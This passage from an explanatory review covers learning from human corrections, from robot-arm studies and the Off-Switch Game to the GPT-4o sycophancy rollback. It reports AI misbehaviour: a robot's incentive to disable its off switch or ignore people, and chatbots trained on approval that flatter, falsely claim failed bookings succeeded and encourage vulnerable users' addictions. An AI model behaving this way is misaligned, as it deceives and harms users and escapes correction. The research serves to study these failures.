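Wang and Fitzgerald converted each correction into a series of comparisons. To learn from a correction's content, they treated each point on the corrected path as better than the matching point on the path the arm would have followed. To learn from its timing, they assumed that the person's opinion of the arm fell steadily until the person stepped in, so they treated each moment as slightly worse than the one before. This resembles Sharma's thermal frustration theory, in which discomfort builds up until someone changes the thermostat.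 Wang and Fitzgerald also tried a version in which the person's opinion rose before it fell, and one that compared the two paths as a whole.

The program learned a separate measure of value from each set of comparisons. The researchers then used each measure to locate the right hole and to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The table gives average errors from when the researchers were still choosing the models' settings. The error in locating the hole measures how far the program's probabilities were from the true ones, and 0 is perfect.

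| What the program learned from | Error in locating the hole | Error in forecasting, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, steady fall | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Timing, rise then fall | 0.239 | 1.11 |
| Content, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Content, whole path | 0.703 | 1.12 |

The steady-fall version of timing gave the best forecasts, and point-by-point content was best at locating the hole. A model that used both did well on the two tasks but was not significantly better than the best single source on either. The models also worked about as well on people whose corrections they had not seen in training.

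The forecasts are less useful than they look, because the program had information about which hole was correct, which a working robot would not have. All 876 trials also ended in a correction, so the program only had to predict when the person would step in, not whether they would. Kane and Sharma's curves for thermostats have the same limitation. Even so, the order of events mattered, because shuffling the recent history worsened the forecasts of five of the six models that Wang and Fitzgerald tested.

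### Corrections are worse than demonstrations

Many learning methods treat a correction as a small demonstration of the right way to do the task. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this with eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely. They supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it was learning, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers separately trained a program to do each task well and used it to score what people did:

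suboptimality = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

A perfect action scores 1. People's full demonstrations of the task averaged 1.91, and their interventions averaged 3.16. In 30.1 percent of interventions, the arm ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant, so the assumption that a correction improves on the action it replaces often failed at individual steps.

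One likely reason is that people who take over must start from an awkward position they didn't choose. The score also measures only speed. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the fully trained robot sometimes preferred different methods, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Some interventions may therefore have been sensible steps in a plan the scoring program would not have followed.

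The same data cast doubt on models that compare values at a single moment. The quality of the robot's action was nearly the same whether people intervened or not. Interventions differed in that progress towards the goal had stalled over the preceding steps. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61 percent of interventions in held-out data, and 17.5 percent of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45 percent, and 11 percent of its alarms were correct. Neither rule is accurate enough to predict individual interventions.

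The rule for when a simulated supervisor intervenes still matters for testing. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods using simulated supervisors and then using four real people. Simulated supervisors that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the real people, but those that reacted to single poor actions did not. Similarly, engineers who test thermostat controllers on simulated occupants could choose the wrong controller if their override formula is inaccurate.

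Teegavarapu and colleagues respond by using corrections as hints about what to try. Their program receives a small bonus for the steps in which a person had control, while the reward for finishing the task still determines what counts as success. They had to keep the bonus from spreading to the steps just before the intervention, or the program would have learned to repeat the mistakes that had brought help. Another method instead penalises the steps before an intervention, much as some thermostat programs lose reward for each override. When real people supervised the two methods in simulated tasks, the program that used bonuses succeeded, while the one that used penalties failed to learn within the practice allowed.

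### When nobody steps in

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person leaves a robot alone as long as they consider its behaviour good enough, even if they would have done something different, and takes over as soon as they don't. Korkmaz and Bıyık likewise treat a decision not to intervene as a sign that the robot's actions were good enough.

This reading of silence assumes only that the person tolerates the behaviour, whereas many thermostat systems treat silence as a sign that they prefer it. It also saves a great deal of effort. In a driving task, Spencer and colleagues' program learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. It labelled the early part of each drive as good enough and, to allow for slow reactions, a stretch just before the expert took over as bad.

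The 2026 experiments suggest that the stretch marked as bad before a correction may need to be long. If an arm heads for the wrong hole from the start and the supervisor waits until the last tenth of the path to correct it, a program that marks only the final moments as bad will label most of the mistaken movement "good enough". Some participants may have waited because they couldn't yet tell where the arm was going, and the method has no label for that uncertainty.

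The assumption fails altogether when the supervisor isn't watching. A supervisor who stops nine out of ten bad moves while watching, but watches only half the time, will stop 45 percent of them, and the program will record the other 55 percent as good enough. A program that goes by the more common label will learn that the bad moves are acceptable, and more data from the same supervisor will only reinforce the error. As in the dormitory, silence is evidence of approval only to the extent that an unhappy person would have been likely to act.

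Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces but does not remove the burden of staying alert. Attention will probably be hardest to sustain when a robot is nearly reliable, because the supervisor may see nothing wrong for hours. Gunay's thermostat learner ignored the hours when a motion sensor detected nobody in the room, and a robot could similarly discard periods when a camera shows the supervisor looking elsewhere. That would help, but people can look at a robot while thinking about something else. The robot studies described here can't show how much such lapses matter, because their participants had come specifically to supervise a robot.

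### Corrections that the robot cannot represent

Bajcsy and colleagues assumed the program had the right list of features. Suppose the list contains only height and tilt, and the person pushes the arm sideways to keep the mug away from a laptop. If the push changes neither feature, the weights stay the same and the arm will pass over the laptop again next time. If the arm also drops a little during the push, the program will learn that the person wants the mug lower.

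Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. A program of this kind works out which of its hypotheses is most likely to be correct, without checking whether any of them is. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses, "keep the mug low" and "keep the mug upright", and the sideways push has a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.0001 under the second. Bayes' rule then gives "keep the mug low" a probability of 91 percent, although neither hypothesis comes close to explaining the push.

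According to Wang and colleagues, Bobu's group responded by weighting each correction by how well the robot's current hypotheses can explain it. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, this is like lowering β for a correction the hypotheses explain poorly, so it changes the estimate less. The robot then avoids learning something false, but it also gives the least weight to the corrections from which it could learn something new. A person would still have to add the missing feature or explain the push.

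Building controllers have the same weakness. Baker and Hoyt suspected that people in long meetings were asking for cooler air when they wanted fresh air, and people at home sometimes change the thermostat for reasons unrelated to temperature. A controller that represents only temperature will cool a stuffy room even if the occupants want fresh air.

### Why a machine might accept correction

The robots discussed so far have no control over whether people correct them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine designed to serve a person would have a reason to leave its off switch working. A machine with a fixed goal generally has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal if it is turned off.

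In the game, a robot can take an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, which may be negative, while the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot tries to get the best result for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose the robot's program gives a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. A rational person will stop the action only if it is harmful, so the choices are worth

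acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4 because the person's decision reveals whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

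The result depends on that uncertainty. If the program is certain that the action is worth 2, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the person will press the switch by mistake makes waiting worse than acting. A program that is unsure where the action's value lies between 1 and 10, but gives it no chance of being harmful, also has no reason to wait. This is a more dangerous form of Bobu and colleagues' problem, because the robot would have no reason to accept a correction for a harm that its program can't represent.

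The result also depends on the person's judgement. If the person in the example makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the program puts the chance of harm at 5 percent instead of 40 percent, e has to be below 0.05. The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it takes to make ignoring people the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The same reasoning would lead an overconfident robot to ignore a competent adult.

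Their own model of human error is more forgiving, because the person errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal curve with average μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, E[π′] is its average, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, π′ is zero and only the loss remains. The robot also has no reason to wait for an inattentive person who allows every action, because waiting is worth the same as acting.

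Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The game also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could find out another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself whether to act.

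## Learning from the ratings people give chatbots

People can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, or type another message explaining what was wrong with it. Companies use this feedback to train the language models that write the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it flattered people too much. Such ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

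### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered people but validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers.

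Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, then on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes answers to many prompts and the score each answer gets is the reward. Since people can't rate millions of practice answers, developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the rating a person would give, and use its prediction as the score. OpenAI combines several scores, for example for correctness, safety and how much users like the answer. In simplified form,

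reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

where each r is one score and each w is its weight.

The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer gets 0.8 from the older scores combined and 0.6 from the thumbs score, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs score has a weight of 0.2 and the older scores 0.8, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.58. At equal weights both total 0.70, and with any more weight on the thumbs score, the flattering answer has the higher total.

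OpenAI similarly believes that the new scores weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. We therefore don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, and a small number of trial users seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had pushed the model to do well on much the same measures, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial. Gunay's thermostat trial had a similar weakness, because the controller learned from overrides, which were also the main evidence that it worked.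 Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went by the users' responses, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and take testers' impressions more seriously. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with answers people come to regret, but a company can measure long-term satisfaction only in people who keep using the product.

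### Who presses the button

People rarely rate a chatbot's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 software developers at Google and an AI coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6 percent), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2 percent). Nam and colleagues think this is because people are reluctant to interrupt their work. They left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so their figures don't cover people who tried the assistant briefly and stopped.

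With so few ratings, vocal users can outweigh the rest, as vocal occupants can in a complaint log. If 30 percent of users enjoy flattery, 70 percent dislike it, and those who enjoy it are four times as likely to rate a flattering answer, 63 percent of that answer's ratings will be thumbs-up.

Companies also pay annotators to compare answers. Annotators rate whatever the company gives them, so missing ratings are less of a problem. But Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, object that annotators judge isolated questions outside any real conversation, so their ratings miss what users are trying to do. Users know what they wanted, and their ratings cost the company nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, warn that training on users' ratings can teach a model to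 exploit the weaknesses of particular people. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, whereas a model generally has no information about the annotator who will score its answer.

Data from a wide range of users is more useful. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained reward models on datasets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. The models trained on data from more users did consistently better. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared 1,268 users with 10. *Constraining Participation* (2024) calls feedback buttons a more active and voluntary way to take part in a model's development than having one's writing in its training data. However, only people who press the buttons take part this way.

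### People who leave and people who can't tell

Someone who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed or given up. In the Google data, about a third of conversations contained only one message from the developer. Nam and colleagues found weak evidence that some people leave because they are unhappy. Developers whose messages were more negative during one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15). If unhappy people leave, the average rating rises even when the answers stay the same.

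*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) looks for dissatisfaction in the course of a conversation, without using ratings. Satisfaction fell most sharply when a person's questions stayed consistent but the answers drifted off the subject. It also tended to be low when long gaps between messages were combined with abrupt changes of topic late in the conversation. Even people find it hard to infer satisfaction from a transcript. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT use, reports that human raters barely agreed on the quality of interactions, with a kappa score of 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

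Other people stay silent, or press thumbs-up, because they can't tell that the answer is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors that are hard to notice in good answers. In one, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it would delete every account, while the text around it still reads smoothly. The researchers asked two language models to improve the faulty answers without telling them about the errors. The larger model fixed 86 percent of the errors and the smaller one 43 percent. A person who asked because they don't know how to write the command may also miss the error.

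### Complaints in the next message

Many people who never rate a response say in their next message what was wrong with it. An automatic classifier found positive or negative feeling in about 8 percent of the Google developers' turns, 13 times as many turns as had ratings. Negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one.

Several other studies use WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Estimates of how much feedback it contains vary. Peng and colleagues classed 17 percent of follow-up messages as negative, 1 percent as positive and the rest as neutral. Jin and colleagues classed 26.5 percent of all messages as renewed attempts with feedback. Leaving out opening messages, which can't contain feedback, raises that to about 36 percent, roughly twice Peng and colleagues' negative share.

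Some of the gap may come from different readings of follow-up questions. Jin and colleagues treat a request for more detail as a sign of dissatisfaction, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as engagement, and so as mild approval, when they build their training data. A reward model trained under one reading would penalise some answers that a model trained under the other would reward.

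Complaints can also be unjustified. Some people object when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such cases in a dataset of about 186,000. With the correction, their reward model scored a proper refusal higher in 90.4 percent of test cases, up from 28.5 percent without it. But on harmless requests, the share of cases in which it scored a helpful answer higher fell from 97 to 72 percent.

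Praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that people tended to praise a model when it complied with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. The researchers therefore focused on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. With WildChat data, letting the stronger model see the complaints raised one small model's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on a test of longer, harder questions from 27.97 to 23.38.

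Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that automatic judges partly explain such disappointing results. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without feedback, using both planted errors and real complaints. A judge then read the original question and both revisions and chose the better revision. The last column of the table covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback was the only one that fixed the problem.

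| Who revised the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The figures for real complaints are unreliable, because the automatic check on whether a revision fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The results for planted errors still show that a judge can miss a correction that a user had to point out. But in the studies by Jin and colleagues and by Liu, Zhang and Choi, feedback added less than the table might suggest.

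Jin and colleagues trained a small model on answers rewritten in response to complaints. An automatic judge imitating the user preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5 percent of the time before training and 52 percent after. Training on answers the model had written again without seeing the complaint reached 46.3 percent, so the complaints account for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. The gains nearly disappeared without a separate reward model to discard poor rewrites.

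Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with labels such as "complaint" and "praise". Their method compares how likely the model was to write each word of its answer before and after it sees the user's next message:

change = ln P(word | conversation, next message) − ln P(word | conversation)

In their example, a user asks for YES or NO only, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.4 to 0.02 (invented figures), the log probability changes by ln(0.02/0.4), or about −3, and training makes such additions less likely. An unrelated next message leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged, though a change of subject sometimes raised them slightly, so the model learns almost nothing from it. This method treats silence more cautiously than a thermostat that counts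 every hour without an override or complaint as approval.

The improvements were mostly modest. When the researchers used conversations selected because they contained feedback, one model's win rate on a general benchmark rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and its score on hard maths and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7 percent, and the maths and coding score fell to 13.4. The researchers also dropped about 6,000 of 20,000 selected conversations because the user never replied.

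### Models trained on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues showed the danger of training on approval several months before the GPT-4o update. They started with small, publicly available models whose developers had trained them to be safe, and had other language models play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the models on these ratings, then repeated this with the newly trained models over several rounds.

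In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. They tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users with problems such as substance abuse wanted encouragement to continue the behavior, and the chatbot learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy setting easy to win over in this way. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An invented example shows why training leads to this. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 70 percent of the time and harmful encouragement 20 percent of the time, while the 2 percent approve of honest advice 10 percent of the time and harmful encouragement 90 percent of the time.

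honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.688

encouraging everyone: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214

encouraging only the 2 percent: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704

The third policy scores highest, 1.6 percentage points above honesty. A developer comparing average approval would take this for a small improvement, although the policy harms nearly everyone in the vulnerable group.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. Adding safety data to the training helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead of lying to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the trained models from the originals.

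Williams and colleagues simulated all of their users and concede that some of the reactions were unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people respond in this way. The GPT-4o update later showed that a model trained partly on real ratings could become markedly more sycophantic, though nobody has shown that it singled out vulnerable users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead tested how real people responded to chatbots that researchers had steered towards manipulation. Participants rated the chatbot afterwards, including on whether its priority was to help them make the best decision. They rated conversations about health less favourably than those about money or policy, which suggests that ratings depend on the subject as well as on how the chatbot behaves.

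### Where the comparison with thermostats breaks down

A controller has to decide whose preferences to follow because a room has only one temperature at a time, whereas a chatbot can give a short answer to one person and a long one to another. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50 percent preferred full answers and 36 percent concise ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an automatic classifier labeled only 48 percent of real feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan, and applying it to all users would be a mistake.

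People also notice at once when they are cold, but a bad chatbot answer may look fine for weeks or forever. A building operator who got honest reports from every occupant would know who was uncomfortable, but a developer who got honest ratings of every answer from every user still wouldn't know which answers were wrong. Inverse probability weighting can correct for who reports, but not for mistakes in the reports.

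A chatbot can also change the rater's mind, whereas a thermostat cannot persuade a cold person that the room is warm. The booking chatbot could make a customer doubt that the trip was a good idea, and some of its approval would then come from people it had misled.

### Panels, voting rules and personal answers

One remedy is to recruit a panel that resembles the population and have every member rate the same answers. This removes most of the bias towards people who like giving ratings, and it keeps the model from learning much about individual raters. OpenAI's planned opt-in early testing phase doesn't provide a representative sample, because volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts. Even a representative panel judges answers to other people's questions, though, and its members may miss the same errors that users miss.

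A panel also needs a rule for combining its ratings, and averaging can override a minority no matter how carefully the organisers choose the members. Suppose two political groups of equal size make up a population. One answer to a political question pleases 90 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, and another pleases 60 percent of each. Averaging favours the first answer, by 65 percent to 60. Comparing approval in the less satisfied group favours the second, by 60 percent to 40.

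*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses approval to assess neutrality in a large human evaluation. Participants answered seven questions about each response and could explain their views in their own words, which reveals more about why they disagree than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does. Anyone who judges neutrality this way still has to decide which groups count, and an answer that every group likes may be false.

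Another approach is to keep the disagreement in the reward model. Peng and colleagues' model estimates the probability of each of four levels of satisfaction, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for explicit praise, and then reduces them to one expected score:

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If half of users would reject an answer and half would praise it, the score is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. If half would rate it 2 and half 3, the score is also 2.5 (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0). A developer could keep all the probabilities and have the chatbot ask a question, or offer two versions, when opinions are likely to split. However, the probabilities mix real disagreement with the model's own uncertainty, and separating the two would require asking several people about the same answer. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*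 (2025) addresses the related problem of estimating satisfaction without overlooking users with minority preferences.

Developers can also avoid some of the voting by adapting the chatbot to each person. In simulations, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method learned a user's preferred style well enough after 50 exchanges to beat the original model more than 85 percent of the time, and it switched styles when the preference changed. They warn that users could steer such a model towards unsafe behaviour. Williams and colleagues' results point to the opposite risk, that the model learns which users it can steer. Adapting the length and tone of answers seems fairly safe, but adapting the facts or advice can lead a chatbot to encourage someone's addiction.

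People can also state their preferences directly. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users and proposed letting them choose among several personalities. A stated choice is easier to interpret than a thumbs-up, and the model has less influence over it. But if people treat this setting as the Delaware students treated their thermostats, many will never change it and will keep the default OpenAI chose.
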